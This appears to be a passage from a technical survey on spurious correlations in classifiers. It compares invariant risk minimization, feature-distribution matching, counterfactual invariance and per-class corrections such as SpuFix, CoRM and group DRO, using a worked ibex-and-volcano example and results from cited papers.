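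Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. With the usual losses, the constraint requires each value of $\Phi$ to have the same label probabilities in every environment where it occurs.

If $\Phi$ contains all three features, it fails, because an animal with ridged horns on a mountain is an ibex with probability 97% in the north but 31% in the south. Without $M$, $\Phi$ passes, because an animal with ridged horns is an ibex with probability 80% in both regions and a landscape is a volcano with probability 50% in both. The gated representation also passes. The ideal form of IRM selects the gated representation because its average loss is lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.60 without $M$. It therefore uses the mountain for volcanoes and ignores it for ibexes.

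Lakes with mountains behind them do no harm here if they are equally common in both regions. At the earlier rate of 10%, a landscape with a mountain is a volcano 91% of the time in both regions.

IRM can even rule out dropping the mountain feature $M$. Suppose the south has 40% volcanoes and 10% lakes instead of 25% of each. Without $M$, the probability that a landscape is a volcano is 50% in the north and 80% in the south, so no single classifier is optimal in both. With the gated representation, a landscape with a mountain is a volcano in both.

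The example is easy because the two regions have exactly opposite correlations. ERM trained on equal amounts of data from both would also learn to ignore the mountain when choosing between ibex and goat. IRM has an advantage when the correlation has the same direction in both regions, for example when mountains appear with 90% of ibexes and 10% of goats in one region and with 80% and 20% in the other. ERM would then rely on the mountain. IRM would ignore it, but only by detecting that the probability of an ibex given horns and a mountain differs between the regions, at 97% in one and 94% in the other.

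Requiring exact invariance can also rule out useful features. If only 60% of southern ibexes had ridged horns, a southern animal with ridged horns would be an ibex with probability 75% instead of 80%. IRM would have to ignore the horns, and accuracy would fall to 75%. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) proposes dividing the environments into groups and requiring invariance only within each group. A predictor can then keep an informative feature whose meaning differs between groups and still discard the spurious ones.

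### Equal feature distributions

Many methods instead require the features to have the same distribution in every environment:

$$P^{\text{north}}(\Phi) = P^{\text{south}}(\Phi)$$

They come mainly from domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from the target environment. The developer can check the requirement without labels, but this is also its weakness.

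In both regions, half of all photographs and half of the animal photographs show a mountain. A representation made of $A$ and $M$ therefore has the same distribution in the north and the south, although a classifier that uses it is right 95% of the time in the north and 55% in the south. Adding the horns would violate the requirement, because 18.5% of northern photographs and 6.5% of southern ones show both an animal with ridged horns and a mountain. The gated representation also meets the requirement, but training with labels only from the north would select $A$ and $M$, because they fit those labels better.

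The usual justification for matching distributions is a bound on the error in the new environment, which Arjovsky and colleagues discuss:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{south}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{north}} + \text{Distance} + \lambda^\star$$

The distance is between the two feature distributions, and $\lambda^\star$ is the lowest total error that a single classifier on $\Phi$ could have across the two regions. Methods reduce the first two terms and often treat $\lambda^\star$ as a constant, but it depends on the representation. The three terms are 5%, 0 and 50% for $A$ and $M$, and 10%, 0 and 20% for the gated representation. A method that ignores $\lambda^\star$ therefore wrongly chooses $A$ and $M$ over the gated representation.

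Another problem arises when a class is more common in one environment than in another. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a class that makes up half of the data in one environment and 90% in a second. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict the class equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment can therefore be at most 60% accurate in the second. (The paper gives 20%, apparently by mistake.) Likewise, the gated representation would no longer pass if volcanoes made up 40% of the data in the south.

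### Equal distributions within each class

Matching the distributions separately for each class avoids both problems:

$$P^{\text{north}}(\Phi \mid Y) = P^{\text{south}}(\Phi \mid Y)$$

The mountain now fails the invariance requirement as a plain feature, because it appears with 90% of ibexes in the north and 10% in the south. The gated representation meets the requirement even if volcanoes are more common in one region.

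Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, derive a bound that treats each class separately in this way. It limits the error in a new environment $t$ by the error in the known data $s$ plus two terms:

$$R_t \le R_s + \sum_c |\pi_t(c)-\pi_s(c)|\,R_{s,c} + L\sum_c \pi_t(c)\,W_1\big(P_{t,c},\,P_{s,c}\big)$$

$\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$, $R_{s,c}$ is the known error on that class, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. $W_1$ is the average distance the feature values of a class have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the mountain as a plain feature, $W_1$ is 0.8 for "ibex" and "goat" and 0 for "volcano" and "lake". The last sum is therefore 0.4, all from the two animals, and gating reduces it to 0.

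Matching within classes can still remove good evidence. Suppose a larger share of the northern volcano photographs show eruptions than the southern ones. The distribution of lava within the volcano class then differs between regions, so matching excludes lava, although it is a sign of a volcano in both. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for a model in which the inputs determine the label up to random noise and only the distribution of inputs changes. In that model, IRM can keep all the inputs, whereas matching within classes almost always rules out every useful representation.

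The table compares the requirements. Accuracy is for a classifier trained on northern labels.

| Representation | Accuracy, north / south | Independent of $M$ | Independent within class | IRM | Equal distributions | Equal within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$, $M$ | 95% / 55% | no | no | no | no | no |
| $A$, $M$ | 95% / 55% | no | no | no | yes | no |
| $A$, $B$ | 65% / 65% | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
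| Gated | 90% / 90% | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $A$ | 50% / 50% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Methods that must either keep or erase a feature entirely fail when the feature misleads for one label but is essential for another. Invariance is still possible if the representation can use the feature differently depending on the rest of the image.

### Matching classes without labels

In domain adaptation the new photographs have no labels, so a method that matches within classes has to use predicted ones. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, train a second network, the discriminator, to identify which environment a photograph comes from, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The discriminator receives the features combined with the classifier's predictions, so it can compare the environments class by class. The method beat earlier ones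 on five data sets.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Regularized Conditional Alignment* (2019) uses a discriminator that predicts class and environment together. With $K$ classes and two environments, it has $2K$ possible outputs, such as "ibex from the north" and "ibex from the south". The encoder learns to make the discriminator predict the right class but the wrong environment. For the unlabelled photographs, the classifier's prediction is again used as the class.

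If the guessed labels rely on a shortcut, this process could keep the shortcut and suppress a useful feature. Suppose a classifier trained in the north labels every southern animal on a mountain "ibex". All of these supposed ibexes are on a mountain, close to the 90% among northern ibexes, but only 26% have ridged horns, compared with 80% in the north. Matching the two groups would therefore suppress the horn feature and keep the mountain feature. This example is extreme because most of the first guesses about southern animals are wrong.

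### Which kind of independence fits the data?

Independence from a feature overall and independence within each class are generally incompatible. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out which one to use. They start from counterfactual invariance: if one changed a factor $Z$, such as the sentiment of a review, and left everything else alone, the prediction should not change. Since nobody can observe the same input both ways, they derive conditions that one can check in ordinary data. A counterfactually invariant predictor $f$ has to satisfy these conditions, which depend on how the data arise:

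| How the data arise | Condition |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X)\perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The input causes the label; $Z$ and $Y$ may share a hidden cause, but nobody selected the data by them | $f(X)\perp Z$ |
| The input causes the label; the data are selected, there is no hidden cause, and the link between $Z$ and $Y$ is purely spurious | $f(X)\perp Z \mid Y$ |

A film review is an example of the top row, because the reviewer's opinion leads to both the star rating and the text that explains it. Votes on whether a review is helpful are an example of the other rows, because readers vote after reading the text.

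The causal direction is less clear for photographs. An ibex causes the pixels that show it, but an annotator chooses the label by looking at those pixels. In a dialogue written by Arjovsky and colleagues, a fictional student argues that in most image classification the image causes the label. On that view, a mountain in the picture is part of why the annotator writes "volcano". Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor leaves out such information even if it is useful in every environment. If $Z$ is the mountain, full counterfactual invariance to $Z$ is therefore another form of global removal.

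The gated classifier is not counterfactually invariant, because pasting a mountain into a photograph of a lake would change its answer to "volcano". Yet it satisfies independence within each class. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that this gap is general. Counterfactual invariance implies conditional independence, but conditional independence does not show how close a predictor is to counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues treat the gap as a limitation, but when a feature misleads for one label and is essential for another, the gap allows a good classifier to use that feature and still satisfy conditional independence.

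In practice, they add a penalty for the difference between the distributions of predictions with and without $Z$, either overall or within each class. The choice mattered in their experiments with the language model BERT. In one, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that they carried a spurious signal about the rating. After training with the within-class penalty, reversing the marks changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the overall penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and the strong penalties that made predictions stable also lowered accuracy. In another experiment, on predicting a product's category, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no penalty.

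They also tested negation, which is a shortcut for "contradicts" but which a classifier still needs. The within-class penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group and lowered average accuracy only slightly. But when the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every input. Negation varies within every class, like the mountains behind some of the lakes, so fully enforcing the requirement leaves the model little information to classify with.

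### Does training find the gated solution?

A network can do gating with its ordinary class weights, without a special component. If the mountain feature has equal weights for "ibex" and "goat", it doesn't affect the choice between them. Its weight for "volcano" can be much larger without causing the network to label an animal as a volcano, as long as the evidence for the animal is strong enough.

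The harder problem is getting training to choose these weights. IRM as defined above contains one optimisation inside another, which is too difficult to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler version called IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the logits, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies all of them. The penalty is zero when scaling the logits slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

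This test is much weaker than requiring the best classifier to be the same in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows how this test can fail in an example where the label and two features are each $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the squared loss of the best predictor under each method. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5.

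| Environment | ERM | Full IRM | IRM with a single multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Full IRM uses only the reliable feature, so its loss stays the same. The simplified version relies on the unreliable feature even more than ERM does. Its predictor has two free values, one for when the features agree and one for when they disagree, and each of the two training environments imposes one equation on them. These equations have a solution that uses both features. More environments of this kind would not help, because a predictor that satisfies the equation at two rates of disagreement satisfies it at every rate.

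Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find that IRM can also fail even with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while $d_e$ others vary with the environment. If the observed data are a linear function of these features and the representation is linear too, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some representation that uses the varying features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss. Two environments are therefore enough for only one varying feature, whereas photographs have many.

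Their result for nonlinear networks also relies on gating. The representation uses only the reliable features for inputs in a region close to the training environments, and all the features for any other input. Nearly all the training data lie in that region, so the penalty in IRMv1 is tiny. With 400 varying features, for example, the share of training examples outside it can be below one in $10^{21}$. But in a sufficiently different environment, almost every input falls outside the region, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

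Gating the mountain's influence can therefore help or harm. The gating carries over to new regions if it depends on whether an animal is visible, but not if it depends on whether the photograph resembles the training data. Both versions can look almost perfectly invariant during training. The theorem shows that the harmful version exists and scores well, but not that training usually produces it. The theorem also assumes two classes and a single role for each feature, so it does not cover a mountain that is reliable for one label and unreliable for another.

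### How the methods compare with ERM

IRM works best when researchers build the environments around a known shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues did this in Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

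| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report similar success with text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They froze a language model and trained only a linear last layer, using three tasks and three ways of creating a shortcut. The shortcut varied in strength between two training environments and was reversed at test. IRM beat ERM on the reversed test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM.

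Another experiment used a more meaningful shortcut, the names of actors. IRM still helped, but its penalty strength needed careful tuning. An actor's name is closer to a feature with a double role than an inserted token is, because a name can carry real information.

Results are weaker when the environments are not designed around the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues describe an earlier study of inference between sentences in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when they differed in how common a known bias was. On clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed to generalise to new environments clearly beat ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then did much worse than a model would without the shortcut. According to several theoretical and empirical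 studies summarised in *Moment Alignment* (2025), IRM and its variants improve on ERM only if the test environments are similar enough to the training ones.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) compares methods on DomainBed, a standard suite of seven image data sets, and finds carefully tuned ERM hard to beat. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, did worse than ERM on wildlife photographs and failed on Colored MNIST. The paper attributes this to CORAL ignoring the labels, which fits the arithmetic above. About half of the digits are red in every environment, so a representation that contains only the colour has the same distribution in each one and meets CORAL's requirement.

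CORAL does well on *Spawrious*, however. This benchmark consists of computer-generated photographs of four dog breeds on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). In its simpler tests, each breed has its own typical background, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. At test time, every breed appears on a background it never had in training. In the harder tests, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds in training, and the two pairs swap backgrounds at test time. The table gives average accuracy over six tests.

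| Method | What it adds to ERM | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | penalty if the best classifier differs between environments | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | penalty for different feature means and covariances | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| MMD-AAE | penalty for different feature distributions | 71.9% | 70.2% |

All methods scored 98–99% on data like the training data. The ranking depends on the network, with MMD-AAE the best of the four on the smaller one and no better than ERM on the larger one. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method also varies across common benchmarks, and that some of these benchmarks are not valid tests of the methods.

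### What the standard benchmarks cannot show

Like Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task, Spawrious has no label for which the spurious attribute is core. A method could stop the network from using backgrounds at all and still get a perfect score on Waterbirds or Spawrious, so a high score does not show whether the method would reduce accuracy on volcanoes.

The same applies to Colored MNIST, where no label means "red", and to the tokens that Grunenwald and colleagues inserted into texts. CORAL's good result on Spawrious therefore doesn't show whether it trained the network to use backgrounds selectively or to use them less for every label.

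A test on ImageNet could show the difference, because the dataset contains features that are spurious for one class and essential for another. The neuron that Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found, for example, responds to mountains, which are spurious for ibexes but essential for volcanoes and valleys. The test would measure accuracy on ibexes away from mountains as well as accuracy on volcanoes and valleys. But ImageNet does not divide its photographs into environments, so someone would first have to divide them so that the link between ibexes and mountains varies from one environment to another.

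Spawrious would be easier to extend because its images come from a text-to-image model, which could also generate two new classes, mountains and beaches without dogs. A network that had lost all information about backgrounds would classify the dogs as well as before but could only guess between the two landscapes. A network that had learned to ignore the background only when a dog is present would classify both the dogs and the landscapes correctly.

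## Methods that correct one class at a time

A correction for "Alpine ibex" should reduce how much a mountain in the image raises that label's score, while still letting the model use mountains to identify "volcano." Researchers have made such corrections by changing the score of one class, the training images, the connections between features and labels, or the weight of each training example.

### Changing the score of one class

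SpuFix, a method by Neuhaus and colleagues, subtracts the contribution of a spurious feature from one class's logit after training. To isolate that contribution, they use class-wise neural PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Here the data are the contributions of the neurons to the logit of class $k$:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot r(x)$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$, plus the constant $b_k$, add up to the logit. Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average of $\psi_k$ over the training images of class $k$. PCA on these images gives directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Any image's deviation from the average is a sum of steps along them:

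$$\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k = \sum_l \big(v_l^\top(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)\big)\, v_l$$

Adding up the entries on both sides splits the logit into one number per component:

$$\text{logit}_k(x) = \overline{\text{logit}}_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = (\mathbf{1}^\top v_l)\; v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $\overline{\text{logit}}_k$ is the average logit of class $k$ on its own training images. Each $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount by which component $l$ raises or lowers the logit compared with that average. If people have judged the components in a set $S_k$ to be spurious, SpuFix removes their positive contributions:

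$$\text{logit}_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = \text{logit}_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\big(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\big)$$

The activations and weights stay the same, so a correction for "ibex" does not change the logit of any other class. The probabilities of the other classes rise, but the ratio between any two of them stays the same.

To see a less obvious consequence of the formula, suppose that the invented mountain and fence from the earlier table of importance scores each form a separate component.

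| Feature | Average contribution to "ibex" | Contribution when clearly visible | Removed by SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Zoo fence | 0.18 | 1.80 | 1.62 |

SpuFix removes nearly all of the fence's contribution but only a quarter of the mountain's, because it leaves the class average in place. It therefore works best against cues that appear in a minority of the training photographs, such as the bird feeder. It mainly prevents false "ibex" answers. It does not help the model recognize an ibex without a mountain, because the mountain component is then negative (−0.45) and SpuFix keeps negative contributions.

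To find the spurious components, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the highest variance in each class. For each one, they altered a plain grey image to maximise $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A machine-learning researcher then looked at these images, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heatmaps. A component counted as spurious only if all three consistently showed something other than the class object.

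The researcher spent about 45 seconds on each class, or 13 hours on all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components, and 322 remained, in 233 classes, after a second person checked them. Salient ImageNet has 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes, but its criteria were looser because a feature did not have to trigger the class by itself.

The table shows the effect on accuracy and on the Spurious ImageNet score, which is 1 if a network always ranks photographs of the object above photographs of the spurious feature alone.

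| Network | Accuracy before / after | Score before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% / 56.8% | 0.630 / 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% / 84.8% | 0.803 / 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% / 87.1% | 0.882 / 0.907 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% / 85.9% | 0.917 / 0.925 |
| BEiT-L/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 88.6% / 88.6% | 0.921 / 0.927 |

Neuhaus and colleagues see the robust network's small loss of accuracy as partly a good sign. In classes such as "puck", the object is often missing from the cropped test image, so a network could only answer correctly by relying on the surroundings.

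The gains are much smaller for the stronger networks. They had less to correct, and SpuFix has to match the spurious components, which come from the robust network, to directions in the other network. For each component, it looks for the direction in the other network's $\psi_k$ that varies most closely with $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ over the class's training images. This procedure leaves out any shortcut that only the other network has learned.

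The same components also helped to select the test photographs, which could make the method look more effective than it is. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten photographs for each of three classes without using any network. The robust network's false answers fell from six to three for "hummingbird", from eight to four for "gondola" and from seven to none for "flagpole". The network labelled some of the flags "parachute" instead, which is no better, but ImageNet-1k has no correct label for a flag.

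### Training one logit to ignore a direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune the network instead. They estimate the direction $v$ in which the activations move when an attribute appears, and add a penalty on how strongly the logit of class $k$ responds to it:

$$L = \big(\nabla_{a}\,\text{logit}_k(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a$ stands for the activations of a chosen layer. In the penultimate layer, the gradient is just the row of weights $w_k$. If $v$ picks out the mountain neuron, the penalty is the square of one cell in the table of weights. It pushes the mountain's weight for "ibex" towards zero and does not mention its weight for "volcano". Unlike SpuFix, it works on negative contributions as well as positive ones.

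Their ImageNet test is close to a controlled experiment on features that are spurious for one class and core for another. They added a digital-camera timestamp to half of the training photographs of "tench", a fish, and to a few photographs from all classes that they relabelled "tench". Networks learned to associate timestamps with tench. But the digits also resemble the display of a digital clock, which is a core feature for the class "digital clock".

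Dreyer and colleagues selected the classes whose logits rose strongly when they added a timestamp, and measured accuracy on clean photographs of those classes. Two corrections that act on the activations for all classes clearly lowered accuracy, but a penalty applied only to "tench" did not. When they applied the same penalty to every class, accuracy fell again. Since only the scope of the penalty changed, this is good evidence that the drop came from correcting classes that depend on the feature. However, the shortcut was artificial, and a natural one could be harder to isolate.

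The method depends on finding the right direction. Dreyer and colleagues tested candidate directions by adding the attribute to images and recording how the activations changed. Directions from common classifiers, such as support vector machines, had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change. A direction based on the correlation between activations and attribute labels had a similarity above 0.9 and also gave the best corrections.

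### Correcting only some predictions

Bareeva and colleagues correct the network only when a condition holds, for example when it has predicted a class for which the feature is known to be spurious. They then replace the activation along $v$ with its average in images without the feature and compute the prediction again. In the hurdles example, the correction would run after the network predicts "horse" but not after it predicts "zebra".

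They compared this with applying the same correction to every image. One test used computer-generated birds of ten kinds, with ten background objects as shortcuts for one kind. The other used photographs of skin lesions, with plasters, pen marks and reflections as shortcuts. The table shows accuracy on images without these objects.

| Images | Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
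| Birds | none | 93.3% | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| Birds | always | 3.6% | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Birds | for affected classes | 93.3% | 91.8% | 83.4% |
| Skin lesions | none | 83.3% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Skin lesions | always | 61.0% | 63.8% | 51.5% |
| Skin lesions | for affected classes | 83.3% | 78.2% | 78.6% |

A correction must improve accuracy on images with the misleading feature as well as preserve it on clean images. In another test, a green box made networks choose the wrong one of two labels. With the class condition, VGG-16 kept its accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy on images with the box stayed at 27.3%. In ResNet-18, the correction instead ran on every clean image of the affected class, and accuracy on clean images fell to 40.1%, the same as without a condition. Also requiring a detector to find the box brought that accuracy back to 97.6%.

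The four-class example shows why changing activations may not be enough. The trained classifier predicts "ibex" for an animal on a mountain and "goat" for an animal elsewhere. Suppose that whenever it predicts "ibex", the correction changes the activations to match those for an image without a mountain. The classifier then predicts "goat" for every animal. Test accuracy rises from 55% to 75% and every volcano is still classified correctly, but every ibex is misclassified. In this classifier, the absence of a mountain is evidence for "goat", so it needs new weights to distinguish the two animals.

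*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) also decides for each prediction whether to correct it and in which direction, but does not require the spurious feature to be known. It bases the decision on signals from the language model's computation. On one set of clinical texts, it corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct predictions wrong. The tests covered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two kinds of spurious feature, gender and terms for substance use.

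### Adding noise according to the label

Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), by Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, changes the training images. Let $c$ be the core mask of an image, which is 1 on the parts that belong to the labelled object and 0 elsewhere. CoRM adds random noise $z$ everywhere else:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z\odot(1-c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The mask depends on the label, and only the area outside it gets noise. The mountain is therefore obscured in an ibex photograph but stays clear in a volcano photograph, where it is inside the mask. To the extent that the noise hides the mountain, training on the ibex photograph no longer raises the mountain's weight for "ibex", while training on the volcano photograph still raises its weight for "volcano". At test time, the network takes ordinary images and needs no mask.

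Singla, Moayeri and Feizi made two practical changes. Networks overfitted to the noise, which lowered accuracy on clean images, so they left it out of randomly chosen batches. They also added a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the mask:

$$L_{\text{sal}} = \big\|(1-c)\odot\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big\|^2$$

They trained ResNet-50 networks on Salient ImageNet-1M four times for each method. They measured core accuracy by adding noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy by adding noise inside it.

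| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% |
| Noise outside the mask | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% |

Combining the two raised core accuracy by almost 12 points. Clean accuracy rose by 0.58 points, but this is smaller than the reported spread of the ERM results, so it is safer to say that CoRM did not reduce it. Spurious accuracy fell, so the network did not simply become more tolerant of noise.

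The gain in core accuracy still somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the test adds the same kind of noise to the same kind of region as the training did. A network could learn to ignore noisy areas and still rely on a mountain that is clear. Photographs of ibexes in unusual places would be a better test. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi also give no separate results for classes such as "volcano", so the method's protection of features that mislead for one class but are essential for another is inferred from its design, not measured.

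In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) create new images instead of adding noise. An algorithm alters a photograph just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher gives the altered photograph its correct label. If adding a mountain changes the prediction from "goat" to "ibex", the teacher labels the image "goat" and the classifier trains on the corrected example. If adding a mountain to an empty plain changes the prediction to "alp", the teacher can accept that label. The teacher judges the feature's role for each label, and nobody has to list the feature beforehand.

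In their tests, the smaller of two classes had as few as 100 examples. On smile recognition with ten times as many examples in the larger class, the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose from 77.6% to 89.6%. But classifiers trained on better data stood in for human experts as the teachers, and every task had only two classes.

### Choosing which features each label uses

Multi-Task Causal Representation Learning (MT-CRL) is the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose for tasks that pick up each other's features through a shared encoder. It splits the encoder into modules $\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_K$ and learns a number $A_{ti}$ between 0 and 1 for each task $t$ and module $i$. The predictor for the task receives a weighted sum:

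$$\hat y_t(x) = f_t\Big(\sum_{i} A_{ti}\,\Phi_i(x)\Big)$$

The matrix $A$ has the same layout as the table of roles, with a row for each label and a column for each feature. A module for mountains could have a weight near 0 for "ibex" and near 1 for "volcano".

This works only if the mountain has a module more or less to itself, so one penalty discourages correlations between modules. Two others keep most weights small and spread the tasks over the modules. The invariance penalty compares environments. Let $g_t^e$ be the gradient of task $t$'s loss in environment $e$ with respect to its row of $A$, which shows how much each module helps or hurts there. The penalty is the variance of these gradients:

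$$\sum_t \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\big\|g_t^e - \bar g_t\big\|^2$$

where $E$ is the set of environments and $\bar g_t$ is the average over them. A module that helps a task in one environment and hurts it in another adds to the penalty, so training tends to lower its weight for that task.

Across five data sets, MT-CRL improved on ordinary multi-task training by 5.5% on average, with gains ranging from 1.1% on film ratings to 8.2% on indoor scenes. The average gain was 1.4% for a version of IRM and 3.5% for two methods that reduce conflicts between tasks. Without the invariance penalty, MT-CRL's average gain was 3.0%. With MT-CRL, the module for children's titles in the film data responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle" instead of "strip" and "die".

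The environments were the training and validation sets, so MT-CRL used the validation labels. To compensate, Hu and colleagues trained the other methods on the validation data too. The 5.5% is a gain in overall performance, and we can't tell from it how much came from dropping spurious features. The tasks were separate problems, each with its own predictor. Applying MT-CRL to ImageNet would take 1,000 rows, one per class, and environments in which the link between ibexes and mountains varies.

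*ClasSAE* (2026) learns a similar matrix inside a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. To erase a class, the method removes the features that belong to that class alone and keeps the shared ones. Erasing "ibex" would therefore leave the mountain feature it shares with "volcano" in place, which would protect "volcano" but would not correct "ibex".

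### Changing how much each example counts

Other methods leave every feature in place and change the data from which the classifier learns its weights. They divide the training set into groups, one for each combination of a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, such as "ibex with mountain" and "ibex without mountain". Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

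$$\min_\theta\;\max_{(y,a)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\,\big|\,y,a\big]$$

Last-layer retraining takes less compute. It freezes a network after ordinary training and fits a new last layer on data in which the groups are equally common. The name comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023).

Balancing solves the four-class example. Suppose a developer resamples the ibexes and goats so that half of each stand on a mountain. A mountain then multiplies the odds of "ibex" by 0.5/0.5 = 1, while ridged horns still multiply them by 4. The best classifier uses the horns for the animals and gets 80% of them right. The group "volcano without mountain" is empty, as is "lake with mountain", so there is nothing to resample among the landscapes. The mountain still separates them perfectly, and total accuracy is

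$$\frac{80+80+100+100}{4} = 90\%$$

in training and at test. The developer never had to say that the mountain is core for volcanoes, since the empty group protects it.

The protection weakens if 10% of the lakes have a mountain behind them. After balancing within each class, a landscape with a mountain is still twice as likely to be a volcano as a lake, so the classifier keeps its rule and scores 87.5% on ordinary data. Group DRO, however, minimizes the worst-group loss by giving the two labels equal probability, because nothing distinguishes a lake with a mountain from a volcano. Accuracy on volcanoes then falls to 50%. Real photographs offer other clues, such as water and craters, but the example shows that focusing on the worst group can sacrifice a core feature for a few exceptions.

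The number of groups is a practical obstacle. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) considers the general case of $N$ classes and $k$ known attributes. If each attribute is either present or absent, there are $N\cdot 2^k$ groups. With 1,000 classes and ten attributes, that is 1,024,000 groups, not far below the number of training photographs in ImageNet. Most groups would be tiny or empty, and someone would have to label every attribute in every photograph.

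With the table of roles, a class needs to be split only by the attributes that are spurious for it. Treating each of the 630 spurious pairs in Salient ImageNet separately gives 1,260 overlapping groups. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this idea without labelling individual photographs. They sort the images of each class by the activations of its spurious features, then fine-tune the last layer on the images in which these features are weak. For the ibex, those would be the photographs without mountains, and the volcano photographs would not be sorted by mountains. Moayeri and colleagues also measured the accuracy gap between the two ends of these rankings in 89 models and found that different models tend to have large gaps for the same classes.

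Several recent methods try to do without attribute labels, or with very few:

- Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, train one network to learn whatever is easiest and a second to learn the rest. They use both to select training examples. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on the selected tenth of the data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.
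- *SpurCon* (2026) predicts the attribute labels of medical images from a few labelled examples and weights the groups accordingly.
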